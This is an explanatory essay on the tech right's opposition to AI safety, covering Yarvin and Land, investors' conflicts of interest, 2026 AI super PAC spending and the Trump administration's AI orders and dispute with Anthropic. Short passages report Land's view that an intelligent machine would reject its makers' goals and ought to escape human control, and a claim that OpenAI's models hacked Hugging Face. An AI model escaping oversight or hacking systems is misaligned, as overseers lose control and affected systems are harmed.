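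A reader replied with the example of log4shell, a flaw in common logging software. As the reader recalled, it let an attacker run any program on a server by sending exactly that kind of request, and it had been in public code for years, on millions of systems, before anyone noticed. So there was still something important for a better searcher to find. Yarvin is right that thinking can't replace observation, and this probably limits how fast an AI could act. But an AI can make observations too, for instance by testing servers. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so his confidence about computer security looks worse now than it did then.

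LessWrong readers discussed another of Yarvin's essays in *What's the LW take on Curtis Yarvin's article about AI safety?* In the essay, Yarvin gave a cat an IQ of 14, a person 140 and a superintelligence 14,000, and wrote that the superintelligence would not understand addition much better than the person. He also argued that an AI would need people to supply its electricity, while people could manage without the AI, so they would have power over it like that of masters over slaves. One reader replied that an AI had solved protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape, after people had tried very hard and failed. The reader who started the discussion thought that people would have the advantage at first, but that it would shrink as AI became embedded in the economy and in politics.

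Addition is a poor example because people have more or less mastered it. A better mind could find a great deal that people have missed in drug design or computer security, which nobody has mastered.

Yarvin was kinder about AI safety researchers than Andreessen or Sacks would be. He had never heard of one who was knowingly a charlatan. He thought they were gifted people who needed a mission, and he offered them what he considered a better one. He concluded, with some irony, that "the only effective altruism is monarchism", because governments have more resources than any charity and every effective large organisation, from an army to a restaurant, has one person in command.

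Land has a very different view of AI. Since the 1990s he has described capitalism as a kind of artificial intelligence that uses people to build itself and will eventually do without them. "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future," he wrote in 1994. AI safety researchers generally hold that a machine of any intelligence could have almost any goal, even a worthless one, so its makers must choose the goal with great care. Land replied that a truly intelligent machine would reject the goals its makers gave it and pursue more intelligence for its own sake. He welcomes this, and thinks trying to keep such a machine under human control would be futile and wrong.

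Yarvin thinks AI is too weak to escape human control, while Land thinks it will escape and should. Someone whose hostility to AI safety came from neoreaction would probably express one of these views.

### Six people and their ties to neoreaction

Thiel has the oldest tie to Yarvin. His venture capital firm, Founders Fund, backed Tlon in its early days. In emails that BuzzFeed News published in 2017, Yarvin claimed to have been "coaching Thiel" and called him "fully enlightened". The emails are better evidence that the two men knew each other than of what Thiel believed. But Thiel had his own doubts about democracy, and wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed it was compatible with freedom.

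On AI, Thiel comes closest to Yarvin when he doubts how much intelligence can do. He suggested to Douthat that the world already has plenty of smart people and that technology has stalled for other reasons. But he uses this argument to support his modest estimate of AI, and his case against AI safety also depends on Girard, economic stagnation and the Antichrist, none of which he got from Yarvin. The dates also count against Yarvin's influence. Thiel was supporting Yarvin's company by 2013 and Yudkowsky's institute until 2015, so if Yarvin's ideas turned him against AI safety, they did so only after he had supported both for about two years.

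Vance named Yarvin on a podcast in 2021 while recommending that Trump, if he returned to office, fire every mid-level civil servant and replace them with his own supporters. That is good evidence that Yarvin influenced Vance's thinking about the civil service, but it has no obvious connection with AI. In February 2025, Vance told a summit in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". In that speech he talked about jobs, foreign regulators, political bias in AI models and rules that help established companies.

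Andreessen's arguments about AI contradict both Yarvin and Land, even though he is the best example for anyone who blames neoreaction. He calls Yarvin a friend, his firm invested in Tlon, and his manifesto lists Land among its patron saints. But he says that AI has no goals and that people will always control it, while Land believes the reverse. He also expects AI to bring something close to utopia, which conflicts with Yarvin's view that extra intelligence is of little use. Yarvin and Andreessen both compare the fear of AI to a religion, but Khosla, a Democratic donor, has made the same comparison, so it need not come from Yarvin.

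The New York Times reported in July 2025 that Musk had talked to Yarvin that summer about founding a new political party. By then Musk had been warning about AI for more than a decade, and he had supported SB 1047 in 2024. His views on AI differ the most from the rest of the group's, and talking to Yarvin doesn't seem to have changed them.

Sacks and Thiel met at Stanford, wrote a book together in 1995 attacking the university's diversity policies, and worked together at PayPal. Sacks has no publicly known direct tie to Yarvin or Land. Yet few people in government attacked AI safety as persistently as he did, and his arguments were about regulatory capture, censorship and China.

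Sriram Krishnan was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz before he became the White House's senior policy adviser on AI. His only publicly known tie to either writer is that he worked for Andreessen. In August 2025 he called the idea that AI would soon match people at everything a harmful distraction. He has said America should measure its success by how much of the world's AI runs on American chips and models. Someone could hold that view for commercial reasons as easily as for neoreactionary ones.

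If ideas were the main cause, Sacks should be milder than he is and Musk more hostile. Private conversations may have mattered more than outsiders can tell. Yarvin may also have influenced people's general attitudes more than their arguments. Andreessen's manifesto names "the ivory tower" among its enemies, along with experts who think they know everything, which sounds like Yarvin's complaints about the Cathedral. Someone who already distrusts universities, charities and officials will probably distrust AI safety too, since many of its supporters are academics, charity staff or officials. But American conservatives distrusted professors long before Yarvin started blogging. William F. Buckley, the founder of National Review, said in the 1960s that he would rather be governed by names from the phone book than by the Harvard faculty.

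### Yarvin's change of sides

Trump's movement may have changed Yarvin more than he changed it. In *Moldbug Sold Out*, Alexander quotes long passages from Yarvin's old blog to show that he once considered a populist dictator the worst possible ruler. At the time, Yarvin saw fascism and communism as democracy in its "most malignant form". He thought that leaders in all three systems gain power by building a coalition and must then reward it, and that a dictator who owes his position to supporters and fears rivals becomes corrupt and violent.

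Yarvin proposed three safeguards. The ruler would be unelected, so he would owe no favours. A board of directors would represent the country's shareholders and could dismiss him if he governed badly. The country would be one of many small states, so people and money could leave. Yarvin also proposed that every government weapon, down to small arms, should need a code to fire, so that rebelling soldiers couldn't use their guns. Alexander suggests that the directors could hold a code that overrides the ruler's, in case he refused to go.

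He also told his followers to stay out of politics completely, a rule he called "passivism". He forbade a list of activities including protests, lawsuits, journalism, campaign contributions and political parties, new or old. He warned that reactionaries who sought power in the normal way would attract people who love power, and might end up with another Hitler.

Alexander collects sixteen such requirements and finds that the Trump administration meets none of them. The score is partly a joke, since one requirement is that reactionary blogs attract no hostile attention. But the lack of a board that can dismiss the ruler is serious, because Yarvin now tells audiences that Apple is a monarchy and that a country would do better under a chief executive. Alexander answers that Apple's chief executive can't keep the shareholders' profits because the government would stop him. No one has that power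 over a government, so countries divide power among institutions to keep the ruler within the law. Yarvin understood this problem in his early work, and designed the board and the coded weapons to solve it.

Alexander considers a more charitable reading, based on Yarvin's earlier argument that a good reactionary must support whoever is in power. Yarvin even endorsed Biden, apparently in jest. But Alexander thinks it more likely that Yarvin despaired of the country and decided to compromise. Either way, the administration can't be carrying out the theory that Yarvin published in the 2000s. If Trump's supporters took anything from Yarvin, it was a liking for strong executives, and a strong executive could restrain AI as easily as promote it.

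### What the investors own

Andreessen Horowitz owns shares in many companies that AI rules would affect, including OpenAI, Musk's xAI (now part of SpaceX) and a large number of start-ups that build on other companies' models. In December 2023 the firm led an investment in Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models. Weeks earlier, Andreessen and Horowitz had written to Biden warning against restricting such models. They may well have believed what they wrote, but they also stood to lose money if Biden ignored the warning.

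Sacks had a similar conflict of interest while making policy. Revolving Door Project, which campaigns against business influence in government, describes him in *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026) as having extensive AI and cryptocurrency investments and steering policy to benefit the industry. Federal law bars officials from working on matters that affect their own finances unless they get a waiver. The White House gave Sacks one for cryptocurrency in March 2025 and another for AI that June, after he had sold some of his holdings or agreed to sell them. It reasoned that his remaining holdings were too small a part of his wealth to affect his judgement.

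The New York Times later counted 708 technology investments he still held, at least 449 of them in companies with some connection to AI. His spokeswoman answered that he had followed the ethics rules and that the job had cost him money. The number of investments is a poor guide to their value, and many were probably small stakes held through his firm, Craft Ventures. The waivers made his position legal, but they don't show whether he would have made the same policy with no money in AI.

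David Sacks's business associates are also active in politics. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, found that a Utah company filing lists three directors of Innovation Council Action, a group that campaigns against AI "red tape". Two are senior executives at Craft Ventures, and the third appears to be a consultant who manages Vance's relations with donors.

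Business interests don't easily explain Musk's position, since he owned an AI company when he supported SB 1047. He may have wanted to slow down OpenAI, his rival, but if owning an AI company can lead a person either to oppose regulation or to support it, ownership doesn't explain much. Business interests don't easily explain Thiel's hostility either. In February 2026, his firm Founders Fund was among the lead investors in Anthropic, the AI company most closely associated with safety, and linking Anthropic's concerns to the Antichrist doesn't make that investment more valuable.

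By 2026 OpenAI's president and Anthropic were funding opposite sides of an election fight, even though the two companies sell much the same product to much the same customers and should have similar interests.

### Leading the Future and the 2026 midterms

The tech right's main election fund is Leading the Future, a super PAC, which can raise and spend unlimited money on elections but can't donate to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. It started in August 2025 and wants light regulation, with a single national AI law that overrides state laws. Andreessen and Horowitz each gave it $25 million (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna were also among the biggest donors. Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026) reported that another early backer was the investor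 Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded Palantir with Thiel. The committee told NOTUS, a Washington news site, that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025.

The network's donors were willing to help both parties. It has one arm for Democrats, Think Big, and another for Republicans, American Mission. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, found a Think Big advertisement praising Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, because he "fought back against MAGA", Trump's movement, and a Texas advertisement calling the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future had spent $750,000 on advertising for Gober in his primary, according to Axios. Donors who wanted a friendly Congress, whichever party ran it, would spend this way. Those who wanted Republicans to win would not have paid to help McAdams, and the young Yarvin would have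 forbidden the whole enterprise.

Supporters of AI safety copied the method. Public First, a network that wants stronger rules, also has an arm for each party. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit branch, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts both networks in the same category. It counts more than $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors. It also compares this spending to the cryptocurrency industry's earlier spending against regulation, some of which came from Andreessen Horowitz.

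The two networks fought hardest in June, in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written a law it disliked, New York's RAISE Act on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reports that pro-safety groups spent $19 million to help him, and Stan attributes about $15 million of that to Public First. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who got 39 per cent of the vote and told both companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future did not gain an ally by defeating Bores.

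The network did badly in November. Two of its affiliates spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, and she lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". Gage counts three competitive general-election races that the network entered, all of which it lost. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, counts only South Carolina as competitive, so on that count too the network won no competitive race. Its winners were nearly all in safe seats. Stan reports that the network finished with just over $20 million unspent, and that Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

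The tech right's opponents spent more and won more often. Gage's figures, from a count of official filings up to 6 November, give $27.9 million of election spending by the tech right and $44.4 million by its opponents. Another count, which Stan cites, puts the total for all AI super PACs at $79 million. The opponents include AI safety groups, and also populist groups whose main aim is to make the industry's money a political liability. Two of the populist groups, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, together opposed ten general election candidates, all of whom lost.

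This deserves limited weight, because Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House and most of the candidates the populist groups opposed were Republicans. The Democrats Public First supported won, among them Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, while most of the Republicans it supported lost. In one Florida district the networks swapped their usual parties, and the Democrat backed by Leading the Future, Jared Moskowitz, beat the Republican backed by Public First, Scott Singer. The clearest exception to the party pattern is Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles, who lost after Guardrails Alliance spent against him, in a very good year for his party.

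An exit poll found that 56 per cent of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, note that more voters said the same of corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. Although they had every reason to claim the election as a victory for AI safety, they called AI's effect on it unclear. Hashim also doubts that AI decided many votes outside local contests. The results are therefore weak evidence of what voters want done about AI. The donors' aims are much clearer from how they divided their money.

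### How AI safety came to look Democratic

Republicans had some grounds for seeing AI safety as a Democratic cause. Most effective altruists are on the left, and the movement's two most famous donors gave heavily to Democrats. Moskovitz has spent tens of millions of dollars on Democratic campaigns since 2016, and Bankman-Fried was among the largest donors to Biden's side in 2020. Bankman-Fried later said he had given Republicans about as much, but in secret because he expected reporters to be hostile, so the public saw only his gifts to Democrats.

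Biden's order then gave Trump a policy to oppose, and Trump and his party attacked it in the same terms they had used in older disputes with Democrats. Sacks also complained that Amodei had supported Harris in 2024 and that Anthropic had hired officials from Biden's administration. All this gave Republicans with no money in AI and no interest in Land a reason to dislike the people who were worried about AI, though it was not evidence that AI was safe.

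Partisanship can't explain how the hostility began, because Andreessen, Thiel and the founders of e/acc had all turned against AI safety before Biden signed his executive order on AI. Democrats also didn't reliably support AI safety legislation. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and Pelosi opposed it, although Wiener, who introduced the bill, has now won the seat she held.

The explanation also fits Republicans in Congress poorly. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* describes Congress as "essentially unanimous" in defeating a 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman, wrote a bill on advanced AI, the FRONTIER Act, with the Democrat Lori Trahan. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that in October 2026 Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House committee that handles much technology law,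 said he supported a "kill switch" for AI models that "go rogue". SB 1047 would have required something close to a kill switch, which is meant to deal with the loss of control that Andreessen calls a category error.

Republican politicians had little to gain from voters by fighting AI rules. In a survey of likely voters in May 2025, more than 70 per cent wanted state and federal regulators to have a role in AI policy. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found that by the end of the midterm campaign, the industry's super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties. A party that followed its voters would have supported at least some regulation. The pressure against regulation came mostly from donors and from officials such as Sacks, many of whom had money in the industry.

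## What has the Trump administration done about AI safety since 2025?

Sacks and other opponents of AI rules got much of what they wanted in 2025. Trump repealed Biden's order on AI, his commerce secretary dropped "safety" from the name of the government's AI Safety Institute, and the administration directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2026 the administration began to act more like the government Andreessen had feared. It punished an AI company for insisting on limits to military use, asked developers to hand over their most capable models before release, and used export law to force two models off the market.

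### The first orders

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, as he had promised the crowd in Iowa. Companies gained little from the repeal, since by Buchanan's account the reporting rule had required almost no effort from them. But no other federal rule dealt specifically with the most powerful models, and Trump put nothing in its place for more than sixteen months.

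On 23 January Trump signed a replacement order, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The order, little more than a page long, made it American policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and called for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". It contains nothing about accidents, misuse or loss of control.

Trump gave most of the work to his science adviser, his national security adviser and Sacks, whose formal title was "Special Advisor for AI and Crypto". They had to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's order and identify whatever might stand in the way of dominance in AI, which the agencies would then suspend, change or cancel. They also had 180 days to write an action plan. As a "special government employee", Sacks could work up to 130 days a year and didn't need the Senate's approval.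 So from the first week, a leading opponent of AI safety had an official say in which of Biden's safety policies to keep.

### Vance on the risks of AI

Vance gave the best-known statement of the new policy at an AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The summit was the third in an international series that Britain had begun in 2023 with a meeting about safety, but Vance said he had come to talk about opportunity instead. He said that some safety concerns still mattered but that opportunity should come first. He also criticised European rules on privacy and online content, and warned other governments against tightening their rules on American technology companies. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's closing statement, which about sixty countries, including China, had signed.

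JD Vance had made some of these arguments before he joined Trump's campaign. In March 2024, as a senator, he wrote on Twitter that AI undoubtedly had risks, and that one of the biggest was left-wing partisans using it to spread their bias. He recommended open-source models as the remedy. At a Senate hearing that July, days before Trump chose him as his running mate, he said that the heads of large technology companies often came to Congress to warn of terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation. He worried that the resulting rules would help those companies more than consumers.

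Vance sounded less certain in May 2025, when Douthat interviewed him in Rome. He had read *AI 2027*, a scenario by a former OpenAI researcher and several co-authors in which people may lose control of AI within a few years. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause and Americans could end up living under Chinese AI. He also worried about how many teenagers confide in chatbots. He thought the government was not equipped to provide moral leadership on AI and hoped Pope Leo would.

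Unlike Andreessen, Vance has never dismissed the risk of losing control of AI. He seems to consider it possible but to think that losing to China would be worse. He disagrees with AI safety advocates about priorities, and new evidence about the danger could presumably change his mind.

### The AI Safety Institute and the Action Plan

Biden's Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute in late 2023 to study and test advanced models, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it early access to theirs. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security for too long as a cover for censorship and regulation.

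After the institute was renamed, its staff kept testing models, under voluntary agreements with the developers, for abilities that would help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological or chemical weapon. Lutnick also told the staff to look for hidden backdoors in foreign models and to defend American companies against what he considered unnecessary regulation by foreign governments.

The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July. Sacks signed it with Michael Kratsios, the science adviser, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. Most of its recommendations are about building data centres quickly, removing regulations and selling American AI abroad. But some pages read like the work of an AI safety organisation. The plan acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, which makes its behaviour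 hard to predict, and that this is a serious problem where lives are at stake. It proposes that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, lead a programme on interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and on ways to control AI systems and make them harder to manipulate.

They also wanted the renamed institute to test the leading models for national security risks, and they called for more research on how to evaluate AI systems and stricter screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which a terrorist could use to make a virus. AI safety researchers had been asking for most of this for years. But none of it required AI companies to do anything. They could refuse the tests, or release a model that did badly in them.

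The same document recommended deleting references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's guidelines on AI risk, and steering federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI laws. The day the document came out, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" that told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. The order applied only to government purchases, but it gave officials a reason to judge the politics of AI models' answers, which is what Andreessen had feared from AI rules.

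### The attempt to stop state laws

The tech right's biggest aim in 2025 was preemption, federal action to override or block state laws. In May the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate's commerce committee, wrote a version that made states comply to get federal broadband money, and Sacks defended the idea in public. Congress usually replaces the state rules it preempts with federal ones, but here there were none, so the companies would have gone a decade with hardly any rules written for AI.

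The Senate removed the provision on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Opposition was weaker than that margin suggests, because a compromise had just collapsed and Cruz himself then voted for removal. Still, the provision failed because several Republicans would not accept it. Republican leaders tried again in the autumn, this time to add preemption to the annual defence bill, but failed.

On 11 December Trump tried to achieve part of this with an executive order, which he signed with Cruz beside him. Because a president can't repeal state laws, Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the most onerous ones. States on the list could lose some of their broadband money. He also asked Sacks and Kratsios to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety, data centres or a state's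 own use of AI.

In the order, Trump gave Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination as his example of a bad state law. He did not single out California's SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risk. This suggests that he cared more about bias and fifty different sets of rules than about AI safety, though his order threatened safety laws too. The order didn't stop New York's governor from signing the RAISE Act before the end of the month, or SB 53 from taking effect on 1 January.

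Sacks left his post as special adviser on 26 March 2026, but remained co-chairman of the president's council of science advisers. By then he had helped write the Action Plan and pushed for preemption, which Congress had still not passed. His departure may have made it easier for the administration to intervene later, but its first intervention, against Anthropic, came a month before he left.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

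American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). According to the order, Anthropic's usage policy allowed the military to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines choose whom to kill.

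That autumn the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Amodei told Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating for the department, by email that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also wrote that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". He offered more than once to help the department move to another supplier.

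The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made this general policy in January 2026, when he instructed the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The instruction appeared under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". On 24 February he met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries "understandable", but said that no supplier would have a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. Otherwise he would either declare it a "supply chain risk" and cut it off, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to work without its restrictions. These threats contradict each other, because Anthropic would have to be dangerous to national security to justify the first and essential to it to justify the second.

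Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 the next afternoon, before the deadline, Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" on his social network and ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain designation and told all military contractors to end any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. He accused the company of "defective altruism" and of hiding behind "the sanctimonious rhetoric of 'effective altruism'". This was half a year before the administration began its campaign against the movement.

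Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Lin suspended Hegseth's designation on 26 March. Michigan Public's *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban* (2026) reported that she also halted Trump's order to the other agencies. On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Congress wrote the law in Lin's case to protect military systems from sabotage by an adversary. The department's only justification was a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. Anthropic showed that it has no access to a model once the military is running it, and the government's lawyers retreated from the claim. Michael didn't act as though he believed it either. The day after Hegseth formally designated the company, Michael sent Amodei new contract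 language with the comment "we are very close here". Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of a critic, which the First Amendment forbids. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) called the decision a major legal victory for Anthropic.

A month later Anthropic lost the other case, when the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the second designation by two votes to one (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The majority found enough evidence that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she didn't think the law covered "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation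 Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the court will probably agree to do so, since it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

Anthropic has therefore avoided most of the punishment. After two earlier conflicting rulings, in March and April, MeriTalk explained that the company could not have Pentagon contracts but could work for other agencies. Military contractors could use Claude for non-Pentagon work. After Lin's August ruling, Michael insisted that the company was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*.

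Hegseth had a reasonable argument about who should be in charge. Voters can remove a government that misuses its army, but not Amodei. A general also shouldn't have to wonder in wartime whether a supplier will object. The department could have acted on that argument by choosing another supplier, as Lin agreed it was free to do. Instead, it tried to drive away Anthropic's private customers, which had nothing to do with who commands the army. Dean Ball, who was the main drafter of the Action Plan and had since left the White House, joined a brief supporting Anthropic.

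The case also matters to AI safety researchers who don't sell to the army. One of Anthropic's reasons for refusing was a technical judgement that its model would make deadly mistakes. If a company can lose customers for saying so, others will be more careful about what they admit. Several groups had warned the court about this, and Lin mentioned the danger to open discussion of AI safety in her March decision (*Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*).

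### The order on testing before release

In April 2026, while both lawsuits were under way, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding weaknesses in software that the company let only selected partners use it, so they could repair their systems. Officials were soon discussing how to use it themselves. On 17 April, Amodei had talks at the White House that the California court described in its order as "productive and constructive". News outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, was already using the model.

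The administration then drafted an order on testing such models. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that the White House abruptly postponed the signing in late May, after it had invited AI executives to attend. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the postponement to concern that the order would make American AI less competitive. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The version Trump signed on 2 June allowed 30 days.

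The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in three steps. First, officials develop a secret set of tests for hacking ability, and the director of the NSA decides how well a model must do to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer with such a model may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days. After that, the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as operators of hospitals or power networks, whom the government helps to choose.

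The 30 days come before release to the partners, so the public might wait much longer. King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* and other summaries incorrectly describe the 30 days as coming before public release.

Trump presented the arrangement as voluntary. He wrote into the order that nothing in the section on advanced models authorised mandatory licensing or approval of new models. The White House said on social media that it was not overseeing AI models, because such "government overreach" would harm free speech and innovation.

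According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, Biden required companies to report their test results, whereas Trump asked for the model itself but let them refuse. The orders also differ in how they choose which models to examine. Biden's used the amount of computing used in training, while Trump's uses NSA tests that measure a dangerous capability. For this reason, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* considers the new order a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's.

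It is also much narrower. The tests cover hacking, but not biological weapons or a model's tendency to deceive its users or resist control. Trump didn't mention the former AI Safety Institute or Sacks's old office, although the agency that the institute belongs to has a consulting role. The officials in charge come from the Treasury, the NSA and the agency that protects civilian networks, and most of them work in security.

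### The export controls

Ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department imposed compulsory controls on Anthropic. Lutnick sent the company a letter on 12 June covering its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to let any foreigner use them, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees. The law firm called export controls on AI models and on access to them unprecedented. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, presumably because it had no quick way to check its users' nationality.

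The government never published the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* relies on Anthropic's account, in which officials were worried about "jailbreaks", ways of getting around a model's safeguards against misuse. Jailbreaks are a real danger when a model can find flaws in other people's software. But Lutnick's department doesn't seem to have asked many people how serious the danger was. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and didn't need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

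The department lifted the controls at the end of the month, and Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Bove (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests. Lutnick seems to have meant only that the government was satisfied. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* noted that it wasn't clear what Anthropic had changed or promised.

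The administration intended to control other companies' releases as well as Anthropic's. On 26 June, Anthropic's main rival, OpenAI, confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI added that it didn't want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought this ruled out the suspicion that officials were taking revenge on Anthropic after its dispute with the Pentagon. The administration still treated the two companies differently, sending OpenAI a request before its release but Anthropic a legal order after its own.

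By July the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest models, according to a CNBC report that ChinaTechNews reprinted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), but a White House official told CNBC that the administration didn't give approvals. In August officials showed AI companies the finished rules for the voluntary tests. The rules cover only closed models with the most advanced hacking abilities, and so probably only those of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Ramkumar's *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (2026) in The Wall Street Journal. Executives told the newspaper that skipping the voluntary tests would be risky.

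The exemption for American open-weight models is hard to justify as a safety measure. A company can switch off a closed model, as Anthropic did, but it can't switch off other people's copies of an open one. Open models are usually somewhat less capable than the best closed ones, which makes the exemption less alarming for now. The exemption suits investors in start-ups, who had been asking for such treatment since 2023.

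### Safety, regulation or control

Hostility to AI safety explains the administration's language better than its actions. Vance belittled worry about safety, Lutnick removed the word, and Hegseth used "effective altruism" as an insult. Yet officials kept the government's testers working, recommended research on interpretability and eventually asked for more access to new models than Biden ever had. They accept the danger when they can describe it as a national security threat from hackers, terrorists or China. They have done much less about the danger AI safety researchers fear most, which is that the AI itself will be the adversary. The main exception is the Action Plan's proposal for research on control.

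Dislike of regulation explains most of what happened in 2025, and it fits Trump's hesitation over the June order and the decision to exempt open models. But it can't explain the other acts of 2026. California's legislators debated SB 53 in public for months, and companies can read the law and challenge it in court, whereas Anthropic got a secret letter that took effect at once. Anyone who objects to AI rules because officials might abuse them should object much more to the letter.

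The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the new system as involuntary and, in practice, a form of licensing. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* likewise called it voluntary "in name only". Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe models but called this way of doing it arbitrary.

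The record best fits an administration that opposes limits set by anyone else. It has targeted state laws, European regulations and Anthropic's terms of service, which have little in common apart from being written by others. Hegseth complained explicitly about a "veto" but accepted that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, so he objected less to the limits than to a company's right to impose them.

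This explanation has some weaknesses. The administration ruled out licensing in writing and cut its own time with new models from 90 days to 30, which it would hardly have done if it wanted control above all. Sacks fought the states, Hegseth fought Anthropic, and Lutnick sent the letter, and the three may never have shared a plan. Some officials probably changed their minds after they saw what Mythos could do, which would be to their credit. But that can't explain the dispute with the Pentagon, which peaked more than a month before Anthropic announced the model.

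The administration seems to want the freedom to intervene when it chooses, without rules that would bind it as well as the companies. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the result a "shadow AI policy", made case by case. The policy is awkward for Sacks, who wrote in August that AI was too powerful to centralise, and for the investors who backed Trump to escape official favouritism. The government had still not published the testing rules when Conner (2026) wrote about them in *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October, so a start-up that wasn't in the room in August could not be sure whether they applied to its models.

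## Why did the administration name effective altruism as an enemy in 2026?

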